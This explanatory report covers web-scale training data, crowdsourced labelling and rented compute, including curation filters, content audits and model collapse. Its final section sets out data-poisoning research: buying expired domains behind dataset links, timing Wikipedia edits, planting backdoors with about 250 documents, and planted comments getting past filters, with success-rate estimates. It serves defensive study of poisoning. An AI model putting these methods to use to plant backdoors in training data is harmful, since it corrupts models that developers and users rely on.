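# Cloud-Scale Machine Learning: Web Data, Crowdsourced Labels, Rented Computing Power and Their Safety Questions

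## What does the cloud supply to machine learning, and how did this come about?

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software in someone else's data centre over the internet, and paying by use or by contract. The two developed together from about 2005. Researchers who wanted better image recognition or translation needed more examples than they could collect, more people to say what the examples showed, and more computing power than most universities could afford. Over the following decade or so, all three became available online.

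### From a crawled page to a running service

A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, might copy a web page on adjusting bicycle brakes into an archive with some two billion others. Common Crawl, the nonprofit behind the largest public archive of this kind, publishes such a crawl about once a month. A company that wants to build a language model downloads the archive and runs it through a curation pipeline, a series of automatic steps that extract the text, filter it and remove duplicates. If the brake page gets through, it becomes a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

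The next step is pretraining. The model starts as a very large formula whose constants, the weights, are random numbers. Given the words "squeeze the brake", the formula yields a probability for every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that follows on the page ("lever"), works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes all the changes at once. It then repeats this over the rest of the archive. Nobody has to supply the right answer, because the page already contains it, and this makes training at such a scale possible. Baack (2024) points out in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study of Common Crawl for the Mozilla Foundation, that pretraining takes far too much data for people to write, label or review by hand.

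Engineers call the computing power that goes into this "compute". They count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. (FLOP per second is a speed, and the similar abbreviations cause endless confusion.) A common rule of thumb for the compute that pretraining needs is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Each token costs about two operations per weight for the prediction and four more for the corrections. A modest model with 10 billion weights and a trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

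An ordinary processor would take centuries to do that. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is much faster at this kind of work because it does thousands of simple operations at once. Nvidia's H100, a GPU built for data centres, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that peak, a reasonable figure, training the modest model takes 256 of these chips a week. Data centres hold many kinds of chip, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip with half the H100's peak speed counts as 0.5. The unit leaves out memory and the network between chips, which both affect how much of the peak a real training run gets.

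The only thing a freshly pretrained model does reliably is continue text. If asked how to fix a brake, it may well produce another question, as a page from a cycling forum would. Post-training is the later stage that shapes the model's behaviour. Baack describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into ChatGPT. Paid workers wrote ideal answers to questions and ranked several of the model's own answers from best to worst, and OpenAI then adjusted the model towards the kind of answer they had ranked highly. Each of these written answers and rankings is a label. The term covers any answer attached to an example, from "cat" under a photograph to a full solution of a mathematics problem. People paid to produce labels are called annotators. Labels also go into benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with reference answers that developers use to measure and compare models.

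Training produces a file of weights, which the developer copies to servers with suitable chips. When a user types a question, it travels to a data centre, where the chips work through the model's formula once for each token of the reply, and the text comes back. Running a finished model is called inference. One reply takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a popular service produces replies all day. Anyone else with a copy of the weights and enough chips could run the same model, and the developers of open-weight models let the public download theirs.

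### How people, servers and web pages became available on demand

Human judgement came on the market first. According to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*, Amazon built a system to help label the product data on its own retail site. IEEE Spectrum reports that it worked so well inside the company that Jeff Bezos decided to sell it to others. Amazon Mechanical Turk opened for public testing on 2 November 2005. Businesses posted small tasks, such as tagging a photograph or transcribing a recording, and freelance workers did them, typically for a few cents each. *Amazon’s Mechanical Turk*, an account of the first three weeks by the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, collected early reactions, including Mark Liberman's guess that the service could become a new kind of labour exchange. He was right, and at its peak the service reportedly connected more than 500,000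 workers with tasks. A researcher could have ten thousand photographs sorted without recruiting or employing anybody.

Servers followed in August 2006, when AWS opened a beta test of its Elastic Compute Cloud. The blog post *Amazon EC2 Beta* offered a virtual machine with 1.75 gigabytes of memory for ten cents an hour. According to the post, businesses had previously needed to forecast their needs and pay for hardware in advance, which risked either idle machines or a site too busy for its visitors. One early user planned to analyse brain scans, which needed 15 to 20 machines for a couple of hours every few weeks. Renting twenty machines for two hours cost four dollars at the beta price, which made far more sense than buying twenty servers for such occasional use.

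Copies of the web were harder to come by, since hardly anyone but search companies had them. Gil Elbaz, who had sold an earlier company to Google, founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers without crawling equipment the kind of data Google had. The organisation has collected pages since 2008. Amazon has hosted the archive since 2012, and anyone can download it for free. Common Crawl reports that its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages. The archive mattered little to AI until 2019, when Google trained its T5 language models on a filtered version of a single crawl. In 2020, filtered Common Crawl text supplied more than 80% of the tokens in GPT-3's training data. Baack examined 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% were trained on some filtered form of the archive.

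Image recognition had combined web data with bought labels ten years earlier. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, wanted 500 to 1,000 clean pictures per concept for most of the 80,000 noun concepts in WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms. Search engines gave them more than 10,000 candidate pictures per concept, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so they paid workers on Mechanical Turk to check the candidates. The first version held 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. By the researchers' own count, it had about a hundred times as many pictures and twenty times as many categories as the small, well-labelled collections the field then used. A collection of 80 million pictures already existed, but its images were tiny and perhaps 10 to 25% of those in a category were clean. Pictures could already be scraped from the web in bulk. ImageNet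 added the checking, which would have meant looking at tens of millions of pictures.

### Renting the chips

The remaining obstacle was a lack of computing power, which early enthusiasts had underestimated. Jeff Dean, who later led Google's AI research, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training a neural network (the type of model behind nearly all current AI) with many processors at once. He hoped that sixty-four processors would be enough to make such networks useful. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) writes that they actually needed about a million times the computing power of 1990. Improvements in ordinary processors closed part of the gap, and GPUs closed more of it. Manufacturers had designed GPUs to draw computer graphics, but the same hardware suits matrix multiplications, which make up almost all of a neural network's computation. Dean cites experiments from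 2004 and 2008 in which GPUs sped up neural-network and related learning algorithms by nearly 20 times and by as much as 72.6 times.

Amazon began renting out GPUs in November 2010. AWS's *New EC2 Instance Type* announced a server with two Nvidia GPUs, capable of slightly more than a trillion operations per second, for $2.10 an hour. Customers no longer had to pay the purchase price, which, according to Nvidia's *GPU Supercomputing Now Available On Demand From Amazon Web Services* (2010), had until recently limited such machines to government and university laboratories and businesses able to spend heavily in advance.

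The result that convinced the field came two years later, in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with 60 million weights, now known as AlexNet, on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for computer games, not on rented chips. The web and Mechanical Turk contributed directly to this breakthrough through ImageNet, while renting GPUs became important afterwards, as models outgrew two cards.

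Google designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit or TPU, solely for the arithmetic of neural networks. At first it used the chips only for its own services. In 2017 it announced that cloud customers would be able to use the second generation without buying hardware. Feldman (2018), in *TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud*, reported that public testing began in February 2018, at $6.50 an hour for a board capable of 180 trillion operations per second. Per dollar, the board's peak arithmetic speed is more than fifty times that of Amazon's 2010 GPU server. This comparison somewhat overstates the TPU's advantage because the TPU works with less precise numbers, but Dean explains that neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well.

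Amazon's catalogue has since grown from one type of server to more than 1,200. AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026) describes machines that link up to 144 of the company's own AI chips. It also describes a scheme, in place since 2023, that lets customers reserve GPUs for a future date and only for as long as they need them.

### Wide access, few owners

The result of this history can be described in two ways. The first is that the cloud spreads access to computing. In its 2006 post, AWS imagined a developer in a dormitory room who could try out an idea without mortgaging a house. *Ambitious Data Science Can Be Painless* (Monajemi, Murri and colleagues, 2019) made the same case for science, arguing that a research group could buy a million processor-hours, spread over a few days, for perhaps $10,000, while colleagues using a campus cluster might wait days for a GPU. A small team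 can rent 256 H100s for a week to train the modest model described above, which would otherwise require a data centre.

In the second description the cloud concentrates ownership. Monajemi and colleagues observed that cloud providers own the biggest computing infrastructures in the world. They listed this among the advantages, because a group can expand to thousands of processors at once when somebody else has already bought them. Economics also favours concentration, since a provider makes money by keeping its machines busy, which gets easier as it adds customers whose needs peak at different times. This doesn't determine how few owners there will be, but in practice a handful of companies, known as hyperscalers, own the largest data centres. They are chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

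Both descriptions are accurate, because having access to computing power is different from owning it. When the week is over, the small team keeps its weights, which it can move to any other machine, but none of the computing power. To train its next model, it must rent again and accept whatever price, waiting time and conditions the owner then sets. Providers have set conditions from the start, mostly mild ones. Amazon limited each account to eight of its first GPU servers unless the customer got in touch, and said the limit was meant to help it understand customers' needs and had no technical cause. Google gave researchers free use of 1,000 TPUs and looked for people willing to share their findings.

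The owner of a service can also close it. Amazon shut Mechanical Turk permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), and TechRadar reported that insurance and travel firms were hurrying to find a replacement. Several younger companies now recruit annotators, so these firms had alternatives. Common Crawl's archive is hosted mainly in an Amazon data centre in Virginia, but it is less exposed to closure because anyone who has downloaded a copy keeps it. Users cannot stockpile computing power in the same way without buying the machines.

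Each input therefore raises concerns for its users. No one can read two billion pages before a model trains on them, so how much false or harmful text gets past the filters, and could an outsider plant some on purpose? Strangers produce many of the labels, often quickly and for little money. How many labels are wrong, and do the errors make a model trained on millions of them much worse? Cloud providers own the machines, so can they, or governments with authority over them, decide who may train a powerful model? Who could withdraw such a model once it is running, if copies of its weights may already be elsewhere?

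## How is the open web turned into training data, and what do the filters miss?

Most companies don't publish their curation pipelines. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, published the weights, code and training data of its Olmo 3 language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built Dolma 3, the models' pretraining dataset, and reports how many pages each step removed. The models are mid-sized, with 7 and 32 billion weights. The pipeline takes most of its rules from earlier public ones, so it is a good guide to how open projects work, but it is hard to tell from outside how much commercial pipelines differ.

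### From 253 billion pages to fewer than 10 billion

The Olmo team started with 104 Common Crawl archives from mid-2013 to December 2024, which hold 252.6 billion pages. As Common Crawl's *Get Started* explains, users can process the archives inside Amazon's cloud, where they are stored, instead of downloading them. This avoids large transfers, since the raw pages from August 2026 alone take up 85 tebibytes after compression, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The team rented Amazon servers for the filtering and paid about $11,300, far less than the $2.75 million at which it values the computing time for the larger model. The archive doesn't depend entirely on Amazon, since several academic clouds hold copies, as Common Crawl's *Overview* notes, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, mirrors the monthly crawls.

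The saved page on adjusting bicycle brakes includes a menu, a cookie notice, links to other posts and layout code, so an extraction program has to estimate which parts are the article. The method used greatly affects how much text is kept. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, got about 100 billion tokens per crawl when they kept all the text on Portuguese pages, and 45 billion with a stricter extractor called Trafilatura. The Olmo team used Resiliparse, which is faster and more lenient. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, ran both extractors on the same pages. Resiliparse took 6.6 hours and kept 54.6 billion English tokens, while Trafilatura took 47 hours and kept 35.5 billion. Small models trained on Trafilatura's output scored somewhat better.

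The extracted text then goes through these steps:

| Step | What the software checks | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Banned words in the page's address, mostly for spam and adult sites | 0.9% of the original pool |
| Length | Very short or very long text | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition | The same text many times within a page | 12.5% |
| Line clean-up | Lines of digits or stock phrases such as "items in cart"; pages with little else | 2.8% |
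| Language | Estimated probability of English below 0.65 | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Many capitalised words or known junk patterns | 3.7% |
| Exact copies | Identical text anywhere in the pool | 67% of the remaining pages |
| Near-copies | Large overlap in wording | 23% of the remaining pages |
| Repeated passages | Strings of 500 bytes or more that occur elsewhere | 14% of the remaining text |

The blocklist and the rules on length, symbols and repetition remove 76% of the pool. After the sentence rules, about 85% is gone. A page counts only against the first filter that catches it, and the language filter runs late, so the 2.4% it removes greatly understates how much of the archive is in other languages. All of these rules are crude. The brake page passes if it has a few paragraphs of ordinary English, even if its advice is wrong, and an attacker's page of deliberate falsehoods can pass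 the same way.

De-duplication cuts the remaining 38.7 billion pages to 9.7 billion. Copies are common partly because Common Crawl keeps returning to the same addresses. Only about a third of the pages in the August 2026 crawl had addresses new to the archive. The software finds exact copies easily by computing a short fingerprint of each page's text, and it keeps one page per fingerprint.

Near-copies are harder, because comparing the 12.8 billion remaining pages pair by pair would take some 8 × 10¹⁹ comparisons. The standard shortcut, MinHash, treats a page as the set of all five-token sequences in it. The similarity of two pages A and B is the share of sequences they have in common:

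J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a random function gives every sequence a number, the probability that the smallest number on page A equals the smallest on page B is exactly J. The Olmo team computed 26 groups of 11 such smallest numbers for each page, and flagged two pages if all 11 numbers in any group agreed. The probability of a flag is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − J¹¹)²⁶

which comes to 90% for two pages with a similarity of 0.8 and about 1% for a similarity of 0.5. A stricter check weeds out false alarms, and the most recent copy stays. To keep the job manageable, the team split the pool into 32 parts and searched each separately, so near-copies that fell into different parts could both survive.

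Researchers disagree on how far de-duplication should go. Almeida and colleagues removed copies only within each crawl, following an earlier finding that de-duplicating across crawls can make models worse because it leaves a larger proportion of junk. People copy good pages and crawlers revisit them, while a page of random product codes may well be unique. Ettinger and colleagues accept that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, but they removed copies everywhere and later repeated the pages they rated highest.

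### What a quality score measures

That rating comes from a classifier, a small program that learns to use words and short phrases to distinguish two groups of texts. The choice of groups defines "quality". For Olmo 3, the good examples were collections of instructions and answers (many of them AI-written), explanations from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers, and conversations with chatbots. The bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. A high score therefore means that a page reads like a helpful answer to a question. A friendly guide headed "How do I tighten my brakes?" would probably score higher than a mechanic's terse notes with the same facts.

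The classifier only scores the pages. The team sorted them into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 bands by score. It then dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. The final training mix has 4.5 trillion tokens of web text from at most 3.15 billion pages, about 1.2% of the starting number.

Classifiers can catch poor text that rules miss. Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, found that rules let through Turkish text that was grammatical but worthless, such as gambling promotions and pages written to please search engines. They had a language model score about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5 and trained a second model to imitate the scores. The second model matched them exactly 70.7% of the time, but was too slow for a whole crawl. So they used its ratings of 480,000 documents to train a third, much simpler program,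 which agreed with the second on 94.4% of new pages and ran about 90 times as fast. The final filter is therefore two steps removed from one language model's scores, and no step involved asking Turkish readers what they found valuable.

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, cite quality filters as an example of how developers' values enter a model unannounced. Benchmarks also influence models through these filters. Gowtham and colleagues trained one of their classifiers to prefer pages that resemble the practice questions of the nine benchmarks they later used to test their models. This makes sense if the benchmarks reflect what users want, but it also makes higher scores less surprising. The 2026 paper on Gaperon, a family of English and French models, reports a related problem, that neural quality filters amplified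 benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data.

Stricter filters also leave less text. Gowtham and colleagues measured this trade-off on models with 530 million weights while comparing their company's pipeline with rivals'. Removing only blocklisted sites and other languages left 42.4 billion tokens after de-duplication, and a model trained on this text averaged 41.8% on the benchmarks. Standard rules for rejecting whole pages cut the text by 45% and raised the average to 44.2%. The company's rules delete bad lines, such as cookie notices, and keep the rest of the page where possible. They left 27.2 billion tokens, more than the standard rules, and the model trained on them averaged 45.5%.

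Every model in this comparison trained on just 10.6 billion tokens, so none ran short of text. A training run that needs more text than the filter leaves has to repeat pages. Ettinger and colleagues simulated this with models of a billion weights. Keeping only the top 5% of pages meant showing each about eleven times, while keeping the top half meant almost no repetition. Neither extreme was consistently better. The graded scheme, which repeats the best pages and shows middling ones about once, beat every simple cut-off on general questions, mathematics and code. This is good evidence for grading over a single threshold, though the developer again chose the tests.

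### What the audits found

According to the Mozilla Foundation, Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in its archive because people who study it need it. Removing it is up to whoever trains a model. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, took 1% of the files from a late 2020 crawl and examined the 5.8 million pages that remained after a language filter. Three hate-speech detectors flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of the pages. These similar totals are weak evidence that the detectors are reliable, since they flagged different pages and two were trained mainly on social media posts. The third was a word list that flagged 6.4% of pages when it required three listed terms, but would have flagged 17.8% if it had required only one. A list of sexual terms matched 2.4% of pages at least once and 0.7% ten times or more.

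The two researchers also tested a popular quality filter, which prefers pages that a model trained on text such as Wikipedia can easily predict. It worked well against pornography. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 0.73% of the whole sample but 0.08% of the best-scoring third. The filter made little difference to hate speech. One detector flagged slightly fewer pages in the best third than in the whole sample, and another flagged slightly more. This is expected of a filter that measures style, because racist writing can be as fluent as any other.

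A larger audit from Microsoft, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), followed four years later. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered versions of it: C4, which Google made for its T5 models, and FineWeb, a newer dataset from Hugging Face. The instructions separated toxic pages from pages that merely discuss a harmful subject, such as news reports on an attack. GPT-4o marked 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, 2.1% of those from C4 and 3.9% of those from FineWeb.

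FineWeb's figure is hardly better than the raw crawl's, but the mixture is different. Toxic sexual content fell from 2.2% of pages to 0.9%, while pages encouraging self-harm, extreme dieting and the like rose from 0.9% to 1.6%. Some of the rise may be because quality filters remove many shopping pages, which makes everything else a larger share of what is left.

Two experts labelled 491 pages to check GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o flagged 79% of the pages they considered toxic, and they agreed with 87% of its flags. But the researchers had picked these pages to cover every kind of harm, and up to a third of them were toxic. Toxic pages are rarer on the ordinary web, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged pages there. GPT-4o's labels therefore give only a rough estimate of how common toxic pages are, at a few in a hundred.

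It is also unclear how much cleaner data would improve a model. Mendu and colleagues gave six pretrained models the openings of 10,376 web passages. When the opening was toxic, the continuation was also toxic about 76% of the time. This is worrying for anyone using such a model without post-training, but pretraining teaches models to match the text they continue, and the team did not train a comparison model on cleaned data.

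Samples can also miss rare material. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search index over all of one large collection instead of sampling it. The collection held 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of FineWeb, as filtered for a Swiss language model. They searched it for slurs and abusive phrases, and searched three of the 95 crawls in an English collection for common misinformation. The phrase "vaccines cause autism" brought up pages that assert the claim and others that refute it, and the top results for a German insult included a shop selling a mug with the insult on it. Such an index is very good at finding pages for a person to inspect, but its hit counts don't measure what share of the dataset is harmful.

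The gravest known case was LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images that the German nonprofit LAION had compiled from Common Crawl. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. Because looking at such images is illegal in most circumstances, he relied mainly on PhotoDNA, software that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million, so a random sample of a million, the size Mendu and colleagues used, would quite likely have contained none.

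LAION withdrew the list at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. Fingerprints only catch images that someone has already reported, so the cleaned list may still link to unreported ones. Withdrawing the old list also didn't remove existing copies or change image generators already trained on it.

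### Who may still collect the web

A website can use a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, though Common Crawl and the large AI companies say they comply. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) tracked these files and the terms of use of about 14,000 sites. Within about a year, from 2023 to 2024, new restrictions closed off more than 5% of all the text in C4 and more than 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. News sites and forums, which supply much of the fresh, edited or expert text, are over-represented among the losses. Some of the blocking may be unintended. *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* (Mohanadasan, 2026) warns that the networks that deliver a site's pages may block Common Crawl's crawler without telling the owner.

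Blocking a crawler doesn't remove the pages it has already collected. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for large US publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected articles and delete those already in its archive. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Common Crawl had earlier agreed to remove the New York Times's articles, but that *The Atlantic* still found them there in November 2025. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, denied having misled publishers and said nobody had promised that removal would be instant or complete. Even complete removal would leave the copies that developers had already downloaded. The Olmo 3 pool goes back to 2013, ten years before most publishers considered blocking crawlers.

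Large developers also get web text in other ways. The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* reports that Microsoft used both Common Crawl and its own crawler, although it had advertised the models' data as commercially licensed. Some developers buy licences directly, and Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. Others buy from middlemen. Digiday's *Media Briefing* describes a report by the media consultant Matthew Scott Goldstein, who identified 21 vendors of publishers' content and more than 70 companies paying them, with none of the money reaching the publishers. NewsBreak's *Major AI companies back shared signal allowing publishers to opt out* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced their support in November 2026 for a single signal that a site doesn't want its text used for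 training, which may make refusing simpler.

In the United States, developers don't need permission to train on copyrighted work if the training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without the owner's consent. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, a November 2026 overview in The Rio Times, shows that the courts haven't settled whether it is. Two federal judges in California sided with AI companies in June 2025, but one of them said that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic then settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used the case summaries of the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't decide whether training generative AI is fair use. The suits by the New York Times and others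 against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance.

All this should help firms that hold text nobody else can crawl. Meta has its users' posts, Google has YouTube, and the operators of popular chatbots have conversations, some with users' ratings attached. Outsiders don't know how much these collections improve a model, and there is some evidence that open projects can manage without them. The Olmo 3 team had 8.1 trillion tokens of filtered web text and used 4.5 trillion, and its larger model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size on reasoning tests. But Qwen 3 had trained on about six times as many tokens, and a project trying to match that would soon run out of public text. Being able to pay for licences, crawlers and lawyers has so far been a clearer advantage in pretraining than having private data. Private data probably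 matters more in post-training, where real requests are scarce.

### When the web fills with AI-written text

Even the text that remains open is changing. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives between January 2021 and July 2026 and checked them with an AI-writing detector. In the latest crawl, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship or editing. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, so the figure doesn't describe the whole web. The detector also makes mistakes. It agreed with a stronger detector on 96% of pages, but much of that agreement would occur by chance because most pages are plainly human. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. A separate study of newly published websites, using the Internet Archive, also found 35%.

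Models trained on the output of earlier models may get steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. A simple case shows why. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people, fits a bell curve to them, draws 100 new heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and keeps repeating the process. A sample of 100 tends to miss the rare extremes, and the standard fit shrinks the expected variance by 1% each time. After 100 rounds, about 37% of the original variance is left, and very tall and very short people have almost disappeared. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) observed a similar decline, starting with the loss of rare material, when they repeatedly retrained a small language model on text generated by its predecessor.

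The decline depends on throwing the human data away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, their model lost much less. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each round with adding to it. For linear regression, a simple model they could analyse exactly, let E be the error after one round. If each round's data replaces the last, the error after n rounds is nE. If the data accumulates, the error is

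E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65E, however long the process runs. Their experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

Accumulation is closer to what developers do. Common Crawl keeps its old archives, and Dolma 3 draws on a decade of pages from before ChatGPT. Developers also add AI-written text deliberately. After pretraining, Olmo 3 had a shorter training stage on 100 billion tokens. About 58% of those tokens came from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. In one trial, adding math web pages rewritten by another model raised the score on a math benchmark by 18.5 points. Such text helps because someone has chosen its subject, its source and often a way to check it.

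Unlabelled AI text in a crawl has no such safeguards, and old archives can't replace new pages on recent subjects, because a model has to learn about 2026 from pages written in 2026. Wholesale collapse therefore looks unlikely, but a gradual loss of variety and accuracy on recent subjects is a more realistic concern. Quality filters could make that loss worse. Olmo 3's classifier learned to give higher scores to text resembling chatbot answers, so it may well score chatbot-written pages highest, and the pipeline then repeats those pages up to seven times.

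## How easily can someone plant bad data in a web-scale training set?

Data poisoning means deliberately putting material into training data to change or damage what a model learns. Developers who train on web data largely have to trust that poisoning is rare or does little harm. Nobody reads the whole corpus, and strangers can edit much of it. Anyone can start a website, post a comment, change a Wikipedia article or buy an expired domain name. Annotators can also poison labels by deliberately giving bad answers, but they have to be hired first.

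### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the dataset and studied how much damage would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get anything into a dataset. They studied ten image datasets that, like LAION-5B, consist of links. The publisher collects the links and captions once, and each user downloads the pictures later. Some domains expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one can put any picture at the old address. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier list of about 400 million captioned pictures.

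The team bought six expired domains from each list and logged who requested pictures from them, but served none. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or one in 400,000, to make the model misclassify one particular picture. This worked 60% of the time.

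Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on periodic copies of it. A false edit made just before the copying stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker who timed this well could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. They didn't account for Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing, so the real figure would be lower.

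The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the expired-domain method. They searched two of the image datasets for domains that had changed both owner and pictures, and the only clear match belonged to a speculator who had replaced every picture with an advertisement.

Six of the datasets now come with a checksum for each picture, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. The downloading software recomputes the code and discards pictures that don't match. This stops the attack completely, but it also discards a lot of data. Of 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original checksums. Websites often resize and recompress pictures, so nearly all of the other 1.8 million were probably harmless. Three newer link lists appeared after the first version of the paper, and none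 included checksums.

### Why a bigger dataset isn't safer

Researchers used to express the size of an attack as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. By that measure, large models looked fairly safe. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 long documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more documents when the dataset is larger.

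Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean text to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case, a rare phrase triggered gibberish. The backdoor did not work in any model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every size, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

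If an attack needs a share s of a dataset with D documents, the attacker has to plant

n = s × D

documents, and doubling the dataset doubles the work. If n is constant, doubling the dataset leaves the work unchanged. The larger dataset also takes in more websites, and so offers more places to plant the same 250 documents. Growth then helps the attacker.

Two things probably explain why the clean text doesn't dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something. The trigger is also rare in ordinary text, so training on that text does little to make the model unlearn its response. However, in a further experiment, the team taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German at a trigger, and long training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

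Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour than gibberish. It also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into a company's training set, rather than producing enough documents, because the attacker controls neither the crawler nor the filters.

### From a comment box to the corpus

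Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to put a number on that difficulty. They considered an attacker who owns no websites and simply posts comments on other people's. They looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found them on 3.4%. In saved copies of such pages they replaced real comments with planted ones, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the copies through the same text extractor and the main filters behind Dolma 3. The extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters. The probability that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

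0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would need 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts. Most of them would fail at the first step:

| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left out of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| The extractor keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| The page passes the rules on length, symbols and so on | 28.8% | 1,300 |
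| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Software can post on this scale, so the total is not a major obstacle. A rate of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The planted text had little effect on filtering because the filters assess each page as a whole. Pages passed 5.5% of the time with the planted text and 7.2% of the time with their original comments.

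The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Graf and colleagues simulated the planting to avoid harming real sites. On live sites, login requirements, spam filters and moderators would stop many comments. The sample also contains only pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, but a real comment would have to stay up until the crawler came back. On the other hand, an attacker would skip pages without comments, which leaves about 6,500 attempts instead of 190,000.

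The target of 250 also comes from a different kind of attack. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens each and contained long stretches of gibberish. A 37.5-word comment at the bottom of an unrelated page gives a model far less to learn from, and nobody has shown that 250 such comments can create a backdoor.

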